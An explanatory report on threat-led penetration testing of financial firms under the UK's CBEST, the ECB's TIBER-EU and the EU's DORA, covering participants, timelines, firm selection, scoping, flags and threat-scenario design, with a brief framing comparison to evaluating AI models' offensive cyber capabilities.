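# Threat-led penetration testing in finance (CBEST, TIBER-EU, DORA) and what it offers for testing the offensive cyber capability of AI models

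## What threat-led penetration testing is and where the three regimes came from

Threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) is a controlled cyberattack on a financial firm's live systems, in which testers copy the methods of real attackers likely to target that firm. A few people at the firm know about the test, but the staff who defend its networks do not. A public authority follows the exercise throughout. The test shows whether a capable attacker could reach, for example, the systems that process a bank's payments, and whether anyone at the bank would notice in time.

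The UK's financial regulators have run such tests since 2014 under a framework called CBEST. The European Central Bank (ECB) published its own framework, TIBER-EU (threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming), in 2018 and revised it in January 2025. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now makes the tests compulsory for selected firms.

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities have a related problem. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, in this case how well it can carry out cyberattacks, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In both fields, testers with limited time try to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve, and the organisation under test has a stake in the answer. Finance has had more than a decade to write rules for that situation, which makes the comparison useful. However,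 a bank's test uses attackers to measure the defence, whereas a capability evaluation measures the attacking model.

### Penetration tests, red-team exercises and threat-led tests

In an ordinary penetration test, specialists look for weaknesses in a defined system and report the ones they could exploit. The ECB says in its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) that these tests are detailed and useful for finding technical and configuration faults, often in a single system, but do not assess a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its people, processes and technology.

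A red-team exercise gives the testers an objective to reach rather than a system to examine. They may try any agreed route, including a deceptive email or a phone call to the helpdesk, and the defenders do not know about the test. The exercise therefore tests how well the organisation detects and responds to an attack, as well as how well it prevents one.

A threat-led test is a red-team exercise that gives the testers less discretion than usual. They imitate attackers that threat intelligence identifies as "posing a genuine threat", in the words of the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (SSM is the Single Supervisory Mechanism, the EU's system of banking supervision). They target the live systems that support the firm's most important activities, and an authority checks that the test follows the rules.

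An imaginary bank processes payments for thousands of companies. It has a mobile app and a helpdesk, and an outside supplier runs its data centre.

An ordinary penetration test of the app might reveal that one customer can read another's statements by changing a number in a web address. The bank should fix that at once, but it would still not know whether the helpdesk would reset a password for a stranger with a plausible story, or whether an intruder on an office laptop could move through the network to the payment system.

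Suppose the bank then hires a red team and tells it to reach the payment system. The testers talk the helpdesk into a password reset, log in as a junior employee and find an administrator's credentials in a shared folder. Five weeks later they are inside the payment system. Two alarms went off, but an analyst closed both as false. The bank has learned a good deal about how small failures combine, but not whether any real criminal group works like this, because the testers used the methods they preferred. The bank also chose the target itself, and may have left out the supplier's data centre because testing it was awkward. The bank doesn't have to show the report to anyone outside.

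In a threat-led test, an intelligence company would first study who attacks banks like the one being tested. It might find a group that enters through software suppliers and watches for months before sending false payment instructions. The testers would copy that group's methods. If they could not get in through the supplier in the time available, the bank could let them in (a "leg-up") to find out what would have happened next. The authority would see the scope and plan before the test, and the findings and proposed repairs afterwards.

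Even this test would miss some flaws, and could easily miss the fault in the mobile app, because testers follow a few attack paths rather than look for every flaw. If the intelligence company picks the wrong group of attackers, the bank prepares for the wrong attack. The ECB also concedes that real attackers may have months to prepare and don't face the legal and ethical limits that testers do.

DORA keeps simpler methods alongside threat-led tests. In the text published by the Council of the EU, its recitals describe tests ranging from vulnerability scans, questionnaires and source code reviews to threat-led tests, which the law reserves for firms mature enough in their technology to reasonably carry them out. This seems sensible, because a bank that has never scanned its own servers can find their weaknesses much more cheaply with the simpler methods.

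### The participants

The three regimes use almost the same cast under slightly different names.

The **authority** oversees the test. DORA's term is the TLPT authority, and for banks that the ECB classes as significant, it is the ECB. The technical standards are the EU's binding detailed rules, set out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). Under them, the authority names a test manager for each test, who follows it and checks that it obeys the rules, and at least one alternate.

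The **control team** is the small group of people in the firm who know about the test and run it. CBEST calls it the control group. Some of its members sit at the top of the firm's escalation chain for security incidents, so that they hear quickly if the defenders spot something and can stop a false emergency from reaching outsiders such as the police.

The **blue team** is everyone who defends the firm's systems and does not know about the test. It can include employees of the firm's technology suppliers.

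The **threat intelligence provider** is the outside company that studies who might attack the firm and proposes scenarios. The **testers**, or red team, carry out the attack.

The firm is responsible for the test. It hires the intelligence company and the testers, manages the risks and pays for the work. The ECB states that the test manager is not accountable for how the test is run or for its results. CBEST is called "regulator-led", but the firm's control group still organises all the activities, including the meetings with the regulator.

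The regimes differ more over how closely the test should be tied to ordinary supervision. In the UK, according to the Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulator's team includes supervisors and cyber specialists, and it uses the results to form a view of the firm's security. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities to keep test managers from supervising the same firm during the test, partly to encourage learning and protect secrecy. Once a significant bank's test is over, however, the team that supervises the bank assesses the results and the plan for fixing the weaknesses found.

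### From notification to closure

A test begins with a letter from the authority. The firm forms its control team, proposes which activities and systems the test will cover, and hires the two providers. The intelligence company then studies the firm from the outside, much as an attacker would, and combines what it finds with evidence about active criminal and state groups. The scenarios are based on this research, and the testers turn them into an attack plan.

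During the attack, the testers try to enter the firm's systems, move through them and reach the "flags", which are agreed objectives such as the ability to alter data in a particular payment system. They report to the control team as they go, and in EU tests they must update both the control team and the test manager at least weekly.

When the attack ends, the control team tells the blue team about the test. In the EU procedure, the testers and defenders each write a report, then replay the attack together to compare what the testers did with what the defenders saw. They also hold a purple-teaming exercise, in which they work together on weaknesses the attack exposed or steps it never reached. The firm writes a remediation plan, and the authority issues an attestation confirming that the test followed the rules. CBEST also ends with a remediation plan, and the regulator supervises how the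 firm carries it out.

The full version of the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide* gives indicative durations for each phase. The EU figures are a mix of deadlines, minimums and estimates.

| Stage | CBEST, indicative | TIBER-EU and DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | about 6 weeks | at most 6 months |
| Threat intelligence | about 10 weeks | 4 to 6 weeks, then 2 to 3 weeks for the attack plan |
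| Attack | about 14 weeks | at least 12 weeks |
| Closure | about 4 weeks | up to 10 weeks for reports and joint exercises, then up to 8 weeks for the summary and remediation plan |

The UK phases add up to 34 weeks, or roughly eight months, but the regulators find that the average CBEST project takes around 9 to 12 months. The Bank of England says the timing depends on how quickly the firm can hire its providers, whether those providers are available, and the nature of the remediation plan. It also warns firms not to treat the figures as a fixed schedule, and expects them to extend the attack if 14 weeks is too short to cover the agreed scope.

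An EU test could last longer. If preparation and closure both ran to their limits and the attack took the minimum 12 weeks, the test would take 62 to 65 weeks, not counting the time the test manager needs to assess the reports. The intelligence phase is longer in the UK partly because CBEST includes a draft of the attack plan in it.

### How the regimes came about

The Bank of England launched CBEST to protect the stability of the financial system as well as the security of each bank, because it thought the tests that banks were already buying were inadequate for this. In ITPro's news report of the launch, *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework*, Ian Glover, then president of CREST, the industry body that helped to design the scheme's accreditations, said that existing penetration tests gave good assurance against traditional attacks but did not address more sophisticated ones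 on critical assets. Andrew Gracie, an executive director at the Bank, said that the results should provide "a direct readout on a firm's capability to withstand cyber attacks", meaning the attacks that current intelligence suggested could do most harm to financial stability.

Other countries wanted similar schemes, but a bank operating in five countries might then face five incompatible tests of the same computers. The ECB and the EU's national central banks developed TIBER-EU as a common method, and the ECB published it in May 2018. An authority that adopts the framework can accept a test overseen by another adopting authority instead of ordering its own. The ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* lists 20 countries that have adopted the framework, including Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are outside the EU.

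Adoption was voluntary, so coverage remained uneven. DORA, a much broader law on how financial firms manage technology risk, made testing mandatory for selected firms. The EU's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* (EUR-Lex), explains that the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis had dealt with technology risks only indirectly and in some areas. The EU adopted DORA in December 2022 and set it to apply from 17 January 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). DORA's article on threat-led tests, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (European Union, 2022), requires the selected firms to test their live production systems at least every three years, although an authority may change the interval for a particular firm.

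That article also ordered the EU's financial supervisory agencies to draft the detailed rules "in accordance with the TIBER-EU framework", which made a voluntary handbook the model for binding law. The ECB then revised TIBER-EU in January 2025 to fit the forthcoming rules. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) lists the changes, which include strict deadlines and compulsory purple teaming. The revision also renamed the "white team" the "control team".

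The Commission adopted the technical standards on 13 February 2025, but they appeared in the EU's Official Journal only on 18 June and entered into force on 8 July. By then, the duty to test had applied for nearly six months without binding detail on how to meet it. The ECB published its guide for significant banks in November 2025.

### Which rules bind

For a firm that must test under DORA, only DORA and the technical standards are legally binding, and they take precedence over TIBER-EU wherever the two conflict. According to the ECB, the law sets out what a firm must do or achieve, and TIBER-EU explains how. For example, the technical standards require the testers to report progress at least weekly during the attack. TIBER-EU turns this into weekly meetings and highly recommends additional daily ones, which the law does not require.

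TIBER-EU has no legal force, but it contains what the ECB calls "mandatory requirements", which are conditions of recognition. An authority that adopts the framework has to keep them, and a test that does not meet them can lose its attestation. Other authorities using TIBER-EU will then not recognise the test.

Using the TIBER-EU method does not by itself satisfy DORA. A significant bank may still volunteer for a TIBER test through a national authority, but the ECB will not count it as the compulsory test or let it affect the compulsory test's timing.

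CBEST is one of the supervisory tools that the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority use to assess firms. The Bank of England describes it as a guiding framework rather than a detailed prescriptive method. The regulators decide which firms to ask for a test as part of their supervision, and a firm that receives a request letter has 40 working days to contact its supervisors and start the process. Firms can also request a test themselves, and the regulators may ask for one after an incident.

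A banking group active in London and Frankfurt can fall under both systems. The UK regulators allow a joint test with foreign authorities if all of them agree, but the Bank of England will recognise it as a CBEST assessment only if it meets CBEST's minimum criteria.

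## Which firms are tested and what is put in scope

Under each regime, an authority chooses which firms to test, and someone then chooses which parts of each firm the testers will try to reach. UK regulators pick firms case by case and name the services that the test must cover. EU law sets numerical thresholds for several kinds of firm, but lets each firm propose which activities to test, subject to the authority's approval.

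### How authorities choose the firms

UK firms may undergo a CBEST test at their own request, after an incident, or as part of a regular programme. A test after an incident helps to check that the firm's repairs work. For the programme, according to the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority regularly agree a list of firms to approach, and they may build it around a theme. If they were worried about attacks through software suppliers, for instance, they could choose firms that depend heavily on a few suppliers.

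None of these routes depends on a firm's size, so regulators can respond to new concerns. But it also means firms can't tell from the rules whether they will be tested.

EU firms can come much closer to working out whether they will be tested. DORA requires authorities to consider how much a firm's services affect the financial sector, whether the firm matters for financial stability, and how risky and how mature its technology is. The EU exempted microenterprises, its category for the smallest firms, and expected only "a small percentage" of financial firms to bear the cost of these tests. The European Commission then turned the general criteria into thresholds.

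| Type of firm | Who must test, unless the authority grants an exemption |
|---|---|
| Banks | Those on the official lists of global or other systemically important institutions, and banks that are part of one |
| Payment institutions | Those with more than EUR 150 billion of payments in each of the two previous calendar years |
| Electronic money institutions | Those that in each of the two years had either more than EUR 150 billion of payments or more than EUR 40 billion of electronic money outstanding |
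| Central securities depositories, which record who owns securities | All |
| Central counterparties, which stand between buyer and seller in a trade | All |
| Electronic trading venues | Those with the largest national share of trading in a class such as shares, bonds or derivatives, or more than 5% of EU trading in one, in each of the two years |
| Insurers and reinsurers | Those that pass a two-step test of size |

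The rule for insurers has two steps. To pass the first, an insurer must have more than EUR 1.5 billion of gross premiums, more than EUR 10 billion set aside for future claims, and more than 3.5% of the total assets of all insurers in its country. To pass the second, it must exceed at least one higher limit: EUR 3 billion of premiums, EUR 30 billion set aside for claims, or 10% of the country's insurer assets. An insurer with EUR 2 billion of premiums, EUR 20 billion set aside and 5% of those assets would pass the first step but not the second, so it would not have to test. The 3.5% condition mentions only insurers with life business, so read literally, a pure reinsurer could never meet it, although the rule is supposed to cover reinsurers.

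The authority can exempt a firm that meets the thresholds if a broader assessment shows that a test isn't justified. This assessment covers the firm's size, its links with other firms and how easily customers could replace its services. It also covers the firm's technology, including how much it depends on suppliers, how good its recovery plans are, and whether it can detect and respond to an intrusion in time.

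The standards don't specify whether poor security is a reason to test a firm or to exempt it. A firm that can't detect intruders is riskier, which favors testing it, but DORA reserves these tests for mature firms, so the same weakness could justify an exemption. An authority that gave maturity too much weight would exempt some of the firms most likely to suffer a successful attack.

Authorities can also add firms. The Commission mentions crypto-asset service providers as a type that may become important enough to add. It is less clear whether authorities can add a payment institution just below the EUR 150 billion threshold. The article on selection requires them to assess "any financial entity", which seems to allow it, but the explanatory recital discusses only types of firm that have no threshold of their own.

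The ECB keeps a list of the significant banks that must test and updates it every year. It may define further criteria that lengthen or shorten the list. Voluntary tests under TIBER-EU have no thresholds. Each authority decides whom to invite, and a country can extend the scheme to other sectors, such as telecommunications. Some authorities handle mandatory and voluntary tests together. For example, *TIBER MT and DORA TLPT MT National Implementation Document* (2025), from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, covers both.

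### How often a firm must test

An authority that changes DORA's normal three-year interval must consider the firm's risks and "operational circumstances". For example, a bank that is moving its systems to a new data centre might get more time, and a firm that a new criminal group has started to attack might get less. The ECB also treats three years as the norm under TIBER-EU, because of the cost and staff time involved. In the UK, the timing follows the regulators' supervisory cycle.

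An EU test that runs to its deadlines takes more than a year, or about 40% of the three-year interval between tests. Tests in this form could not be annual, because each would still be running when the next was due to start.

### Who chooses what the test covers

In a CBEST test, the regulator starts the scope document by naming the important business services it wants to cover. The Bank of England defines these as services that a firm provides to somebody outside it and whose disruption could threaten financial stability, the firm's soundness, the protection of policyholders or the orderly working of markets, or cause clients intolerable harm. The firm's control group then proposes the key systems behind each service. It has to explain its choice and base it on an assessment of what would happen if an attacker compromised those systems. The regulator and the control group meet to agree the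 scope, and the executive who sponsors the test signs the final version.

An EU firm starts by listing all its critical or important functions. DORA's definition covers any function whose disruption would materially harm the firm's finances, the soundness or continuity of its services, or its compliance with its licence and financial law. Unlike the UK definition, it includes functions that are not services to outsiders, so a bank's internal calculation of how much capital it must hold could qualify.

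The firm then proposes which functions to test. Under the rules set by the European Commission, it must consider:

- the function's importance for the financial sector and financial stability
- its importance for the firm's daily business
- how easily something else could replace it
- its links with other functions
- its location
- how far other firms depend on it
- any available threat intelligence about it.

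The Commission adds in a recital that a function's "symbolic or political status" matters as well as its economic importance. A system that pays out state pensions might deserve a test on those grounds even if banks move far larger sums.

The listed criteria do not include the time since a function was last tested. If a firm tests every three years and leaves a function out of two consecutive tests, nine years would pass between tests of that function. An authority could object when it sees the scope, but the criteria do not require the firm to rotate the functions it tests.

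Under DORA, the firm proposes which functions to test, but the authority must approve the scope. A recital states that firms should be "free to determine which and how many" functions to include, whereas the article requires the authority to validate their choice. Under the technical standards, the firm's management body approves the scope document, and the firm submits it within six months of the notification. The authority approves it only if it is complete and would lead to an appropriate and effective test. At a significant bank, the test manager also consults the bank's supervisors before approving the scope.

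UK regulators can stop a bank from leaving its most important service out of the test, but they know less than the bank about which computers support that service, and they rely on the control group to propose the right ones. In the EU, the firm shapes the scope from the start, so the scope reflects both its better knowledge and its interest in an easy test. The authority's approval is supposed to correct for that interest.

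The number of functions in scope isn't a good measure of coverage. As a rule of thumb, the ECB considers a maximum of ten per firm adequate, but it accepts that firms describe their functions at different levels of detail. One bank may list "payments" as a single function, while another lists card payments, instant transfers and payments between banks separately. A test manager has to look at the underlying systems to know what the test will cover.

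### Why every omission needs a reason

The European Commission requires the scope document to list every critical or important function that the firm has identified, and to explain each omission. The ECB allows omissions because a large bank may have too many functions for one effective test. But a firm might also want to leave out a function because its systems are old and the results would be embarrassing. The full list shows the test manager what has been left out, so they can question each omission while there is still time to change the scope.

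The firm must also repeat this explanation in the summary report at the end of the test. But the firm draws up the list itself, and it doesn't have to explain leaving out a function it never identified as critical.

CBEST has a different safeguard. The Bank of England expects the intelligence company or the testers to tell the regulator if they suspect that a firm has manipulated the scope to leave out vulnerable or important systems. Reporting a paying client is a lot to ask of a company, although CBEST providers also have an accreditation to lose.

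The testers might not attack every function in scope. The scope document sets the boundaries of the test, and the threat intelligence determines which attacks the testers carry out within them. The intelligence company has to propose scenarios for every function in scope, but the firm needs to select only three. If this leaves some functions untested, the attestation has to mention them.

### Flags and compromise actions

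Once the firm has chosen the functions and their systems, it has to set flags, which define what counts as a successful attack. The ECB requires at least one flag for each system in scope. A good flag describes something specific that the testers can show they did. "Compromise the payment system" is too vague, because it could mean anything from reading one password to stopping every payment in the country.

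Each flag also has a label for the kind of harm involved. An attack on confidentiality lets someone read information they shouldn't see. An attack on integrity changes data, such as the account number on a payment, and an attack on availability stops a system from working. The technical standards add authenticity, which an attacker could breach by sending a forged instruction that the system accepts as a real customer's. The ECB's templates use only the first three labels.

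The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) includes a completed example for payments between banks, which depend on the SWIFT messaging network. For the availability flag, testers demonstrate that they can disrupt the bank's internal SWIFT infrastructure, causing delays or outages. The integrity flag concerns the gateway that connects the bank to the network, and testers reach this flag by demonstrating a theft of funds through changes to the accounts receivable.

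The labels matter because attackers want different things. A spy wants to copy data without anyone noticing, and an extortionist may want to stop the bank from operating. If all the flags concerned stolen data, the test would reveal little about whether the bank could keep paying its customers during an attack.

CBEST's "compromise actions" serve the same purpose. For each system, the regulator and the control group agree whether the testers should try to compromise its confidentiality, integrity or availability, or more than one of these. The testers must consider every agreed action in their plan, then use the threat intelligence to prioritise them.

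EU flags are preliminary at this stage, because the threat intelligence might show that criminals are interested in a different system, or the testers might find a better target during the attack. Once the attack plan is approved, the control team lead and the test managers must both agree to any change of flag. Otherwise a firm could drop a flag just as the testers were about to reach it.

The scope document would be valuable to a real attacker, and people without technical training have to approve it. The *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (2026), a template from the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), therefore calls for code names in place of details that could identify the firm, and for wording that senior managers can follow. It describes the flags as the firm's "crown jewels".

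### A worked example

Halden Payments is an invented payment institution that processes card payments for shops in its home country and a neighbouring one, both in the EU. It handled EUR 160 billion of payments in 2025 and EUR 175 billion in 2026, so it meets the threshold by exceeding EUR 150 billion in both years. If it had handled EUR 140 billion and then EUR 195 billion, the total would have been the same, but Halden would have missed the threshold because of the first year.

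The national authority considers whether to exempt Halden. A third of the shops in the home country use Halden, and switching to a competitor would take them weeks because they would need new card terminals. The authority decides that Halden must test.

The home authority sends Halden the notification on 1 March 2027. By 1 June, Halden must submit a project plan, name its control team lead, propose a code name, and state how the participants will communicate and whether the testers will be internal or external. It picks the code name "Larch". The scope document is due by 1 September. Because the same systems serve shops in the neighbouring country, the home authority informs its counterpart there, which has 20 working days to ask to observe the test or to assign a test manager of its own.

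Halden's control team identifies five critical or important functions and proposes to test three of them. A shortened version of its scope document looks like this:

| Function | In scope? | Supporting system | Preliminary flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Yes. A third of the home country's shops depend on them | Payment engine, in use in both countries. A cloud provider hosts it | Availability: obtain the access needed to stop the engine, without stopping it |
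| Payouts to shops | Yes. Shops need the money for wages and suppliers | Payout system, in use in both countries. Halden runs it | Integrity: change the bank account on file for a dummy shop |
| Fraud checks | Yes. Halden can't safely accept payments without them | Transaction database, in use in both countries. Halden runs it | Confidentiality: copy the record of a fictitious cardholder |
| Signing up new shops | No. Staff can do this on paper for two weeks, and existing shops can keep trading | | |
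| Handling disputed payments | No. A delay of a few days would do little harm | | |

The test manager accepts the reason for leaving out the sign-up of new shops but questions the last row. Staff who handle disputes can order refunds, which Halden pays through the payout system. An intruder in the disputes department might therefore be able to steal money, even if a delay there would be harmless.

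Halden replies that the payout system is already in scope, and that the testers may go through the disputes department to reach it. This is consistent with TIBER-EU, under which the ECB allows testers to use a firm's entire IT infrastructure as a way in or as a stepping stone. The scope therefore limits their targets much more than their routes. The test manager asks Halden to write this into the document. Halden's management body and the authority then approve the new version.

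### Systems that cannot safely be attacked

Halden's payout system runs overnight on old software. If it crashed, thousands of shops might not receive their money the next morning, so the control team would have preferred to test a copy.

DORA doesn't allow firms to test the copy instead, because it requires testing on live systems and makes no exception for fragile ones. CBEST also requires live testing "unless there are legal or ethical constraints". A UK firm could perhaps argue that a serious risk to its clients is an ethical constraint, but the system's age alone would hardly be enough.

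Testing the live systems matters because attackers often depend on what the people around them do. A copy of the payout system would probably run the same software, but it wouldn't have the same administrators logging in each night or the same analysts watching the alarms. Under TIBER-EU, a firm can include test systems and backups in addition to the live systems, as long as this doesn't weaken the test of the critical functions.

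A carefully chosen flag removes much of the danger. To prove that they could redirect real money, Halden's testers have to change the account details of a dummy shop, so no real money is touched. For the payment engine, they only have to gain the access that would let them stop it. The ECB's SWIFT example also requires testers only to show that they could cause disruption.

Some danger remains, because the testers could crash an old system just by scanning it. The control team has to assess this risk in advance and can suspend the test if something goes wrong. If the risk is still too high, Halden can leave payouts out of scope and give the reason in writing, and the authority can accept or reject it. Leaving payouts out should be a last resort, because criminals wouldn't avoid the system and Halden badly needs to know how far an intruder could get in a system that crashes so easily.

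### Functions run by a cloud provider

The payment engine raises a different difficulty because it runs on a cloud provider's computers. Under DORA, a firm must identify the systems behind its critical functions even when a supplier runs them. If the supplier is in scope, the firm must make sure the supplier takes part. The firm remains fully responsible for complying with the law, so Halden can't satisfy the authority by saying that its provider refused.

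A small customer may have little influence over a large cloud company once the contract is signed. The ECB therefore recommends that firms make sure their technology contracts allow tests on the supplier's infrastructure, or add such a clause to future contracts. In its guidance for significant banks, the ECB also wants firms to consider including the supplier's people and processes as well as its machines. The firm and the authority decide during preparation whether someone from the supplier needs to join the control team. CBEST also allows suppliers into the control group, under the same secrecy rules as the other members.

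The provider may reasonably object that a test would put its other customers at risk. Suppose Halden's cloud provider also stores patient records for hospitals, on equipment connected to the payment engine. A test for Halden could slow down the hospitals' systems or expose their data, and the risk would recur with each test if every financial customer ordered its own.

DORA allows a pooled test, in which several financial firms that use the same supplier take part in one test of the services it provides to them. It permits this only if the supplier's participation in an ordinary test could reasonably be expected to harm its service to customers outside DORA, such as hospitals, or the confidentiality of their data. The firm and the supplier must agree to this in writing, and the number of firms must suit the complexity of the services. The pooled test counts as a threat-led test for each firm.

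In a pooled test, the supplier may hire the testers directly. This protects its other customers, since the supplier can control by contract who sees their data, but it also means the supplier pays the people attacking its own systems. As a safeguard, one designated financial firm directs the test. The participants' own critical functions remain targets, and at least one scenario must include the supplier's underlying systems.

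Pooled tests will probably be rare among the largest banks. The ECB plans to use them only in exceptional cases, when a bank proposes one and the supplier is willing. They are also complicated to run, because each firm normally has to complete every step of the procedure and assess its own risks, while the designated firm assesses the risks that arise from testing them together.

### Groups that share one system

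Suppose a larger group buys Halden and moves it onto a payout system that two sister companies in other EU countries already use. If all three companies meet the threshold, three separate tests could attack the same system. The authorities might instead choose a joint test, which covers several firms in a group that share IT systems or use the same technology company within the group. Unlike a pooled test, a joint test doesn't require an outside supplier to object first.

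The European Commission prefers a joint test to individual ones if it could save money and effort, provided the quality of the test doesn't suffer. The authorities agree which firm will conduct the test, and that firm's authority normally leads. The other authorities can observe or assign their own test managers. For significant banks, the ECB looks at how similar the banks' infrastructure is and how much their critical functions overlap, and it requires the joint test to provide value.

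Under the ECB's general framework, firms with the same owner can be tested jointly only if they in substance rely on common systems, especially for their critical functions. If Halden's sister companies shared only an email service with it, a joint test would reveal little about how any of them makes payments. The ECB also recommends limiting the number of parties, because each one adds people who must keep the test secret and agree on decisions.

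The three companies might also differ in how easy they are to attack. Halden's helpdesk might refuse to reset a password over the phone while a sister company's agrees, and that could be enough to let an intruder into the shared payout system. A joint test that started every attack at Halden would miss this weakness. The ECB therefore wants the participants to decide in advance how many scenarios to run against each firm, and to scale the length of the test and the testers' resources to the number of firms involved.

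## How threat intelligence becomes attack scenarios

Once the authority has approved the scope, the testers know which systems to target. They still need to know whom to imitate, so the threat intelligence provider has a few weeks to work out who might attack the firm, what they would want and how they would go about it. It presents the results as threat scenarios, which are fictional accounts of an attack from first entry to final goal.

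The threat intelligence provider always comes from outside the firm. Under the European Commission's technical standards, it must also be external to any technology company in the firm's group, even when the firm uses its own employees as testers. CBEST also requires an independent company. A firm's own analysts may concentrate on threats they already know about, and an outsider might notice others. The ECB still sees benefits in having the provider work with the firm's internal threat intelligence team, which saves time and deepens the analysis, as long as the control team can keep the test secret.

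### Studying the firm as a target

In the EU, the provider can start from a national threat landscape, a report on the criminal and political threats to one country's financial sector. Authorities don't have to produce one. Where they have, the technical standards allow the provider to use it as a baseline, and under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) the provider should do so. Otherwise the provider writes its own.

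The firm then gives the provider an overview of its business. The ECB's list of topics for this overview includes the firm's owners, suppliers, recent cyber incidents, possible mergers, and any types of client that might interest foreign intelligence agencies.

The provider is given this information, which a real attacker would have to find out, because it has only weeks and must stay within the law. The Bank of England points out that knowledge of a firm's internal network is often the hardest to gain by legal and ethical means, and that the systems behind important services leave few traces on the public internet. It calls its approach "grey box" testing, in which the provider receives some inside information and has to discover the rest.

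The provider finds the rest by looking at the firm as an attacker would. It searches for employees' leaked passwords, vulnerable software, web addresses that resemble the firm's own, and data for sale on the dark web. It also reads what employees post about their work and, where relevant, looks for ways into the firm's buildings.

The threat intelligence provider must not alert the blue team, so it relies mainly on material it can collect without touching the firm's systems. If it needs direct probing of those systems, TIBER-EU allows the testers to do it once the control team and the test manager agree.

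The provider sometimes finds a vulnerability too dangerous to leave open for the test. In a CBEST test, the provider must tell the control group immediately, and the firm may fix the vulnerability. The testers can then simulate it during the attack, so they don't lose an opening that a real attacker might have used. The regulator must also be told about the fix.

### Ranking the attackers

The provider next decides which attackers matter. The Bank of England's *An Introduction to Cyber Threat Modelling* describes an attacker in terms of its goals, its capabilities for pursuing them and its usual way of working. The ECB expects the provider to start with broad categories, such as organised criminals and states, then rank specific groups by their intent and capability to attack the firm. The provider must also explain why it has excluded other groups.

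A claim that a group intends to attack a firm needs evidence. One sample profile from the ECB describes a state-backed group that caused a two-week outage at a payment processor in a neighbouring country. The group's government then ordered it to look for ways into European payment institutions. These details are a much better reason to test a payment firm against the group than a general statement that states pose a threat.

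The provider can then set the attackers against the functions in scope. The ECB gives this example:

| Attacker | Asset management | Payment processes | Processing of personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group 1 | Theft of money | Fraudulent transfers | Theft and sale of data |
| Criminal group 2 | Theft of money; theft and sale or use of market-sensitive information | Theft of money | Theft and sale of data |
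| State group | Theft of confidential information | (blank) | Monitoring of opponents |

The table helps the provider avoid scenarios that make no sense, such as a spy agency stealing small sums from savers. But a blank cell only reflects what the provider knows at the time. The state group in this table has no reason to attack payments, whereas the one in the ECB's sample profile wants to shut them down.

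The final report must include scenarios for the attackers with the highest "threat severity scores". Neither the Commission nor the ECB sets a formula for these scores, so two competent providers could rank the same groups differently. A firm that disliked the result could dispute the ranking, which is one reason for requiring evidence and written explanations.

### Describing the attackers' methods

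For each attacker, the provider has to describe the methods it would probably use. TIBER-EU providers use the latest version of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods seen in real cyberattacks, which the American non-profit organisation MITRE maintains. The catalogue has three levels:

- A tactic is the attacker's purpose at one point in the attack, such as getting data out of the network.
- A technique is a way of achieving that purpose, such as a program that sends out files automatically.
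- A procedure is the particular form that a technique took in a known case. In the ECB's example, one malicious program sent its files to remote servers, and another copied them to removable devices.

A shared catalogue lets the provider name the techniques a group uses, the testers imitate them, and the defenders later check which ones they noticed. UK providers may use ATT&CK or another established model, such as the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an attack into successive stages.

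The testers don't have to follow the provider's list exactly. The ECB wants them to be ready to switch to other methods during the attack, as real attackers would.

### Choosing the scenarios

The provider first sketches a longlist, normally of at least six scenarios, and presents it at a meeting with the control team, the testers and the test manager. The European Commission sets these rules for what follows:

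- The proposed scenarios must differ in their attackers and methods, and must target every function in scope.
- The control team lead selects at least three. The choice must take account of the provider's recommendation, the test manager's input, the testers' view of what is feasible, and the firm's size, complexity and risks.
- The report must contain a scenario that affects the availability of a service, one that affects the integrity of data and one that affects the confidentiality of information.
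- At most one selected scenario may be forward-looking instead of threat-led, meaning that it doesn't have to imitate a known attacker.
- The authority approves the report only if it is complete and would allow an effective test.

A scenario can involve more than one kind of harm. For example, a criminal group might copy a bank's data and then lock its computers. Firms may also label a flag with "authenticity", but no scenario has to cover authenticity.

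The firm selects the scenarios, and it might prefer attackers it expects to defeat. It could use infeasibility as an excuse to reject the scenarios that are hardest to carry out, which may also be the most worrying. The technical standards address this partly by basing feasibility on the testers' judgement, and the test manager can object before the authority approves the report.

The ECB also recommends including attackers with different motives and levels of skill, and suggests considering how much "noise" each scenario will make. If the testers began with a conspicuous attack, the blue team might stay on alert for the quieter one that followed.

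It is slightly unclear whether the forward-looking scenario counts as one of the three that a firm must select. The ECB counts it, which leaves at least two threat-led scenarios. But the Commission's list of what the report must contain includes three scenarios for the highest-scoring attackers and mentions the forward-looking one separately. A cautious firm could satisfy both readings by adding it as a fourth.

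### The golden thread in CBEST

The Bank of England describes a "golden thread" that links testing to the threats a firm faces and to the possible impact on the wider economy. The testers must be able to trace every step of their plan back to a scenario, and from there to a system that supports an important business service. To attack the payroll system, for instance, they need a scenario that passes through it. They may combine steps that several scenarios share, provided the plan still makes the links clear.

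A CBEST threat intelligence provider writes two reports. The Targeting Report describes the firm's weak points, and the Threat Intelligence Report profiles the highest-scoring attackers and sets out the scenarios. Meanwhile, the testers start drafting their attack plan, so they can warn the provider early if a scenario can't be carried out.

The regulator receives the reports at least a week before a three-hour validation workshop. There, the provider presents its findings, the regulator comments on them, and the testers explain how they would turn the scenarios into an attack. The provider can finalise the reports only after addressing the regulator's comments. The Bank sets no minimum number of scenarios or required mix of harms in its chapter on threat intelligence, but UK regulators influence the mix when they agree the compromise actions during scoping.

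The Bank wants scenarios to focus on "what is probable rather than theoretically possible", and the ECB uses almost the same words. This focus helps testers justify their plan, and executives are more likely to pay for fixes afterwards if the attack resembles one that has happened to another firm.

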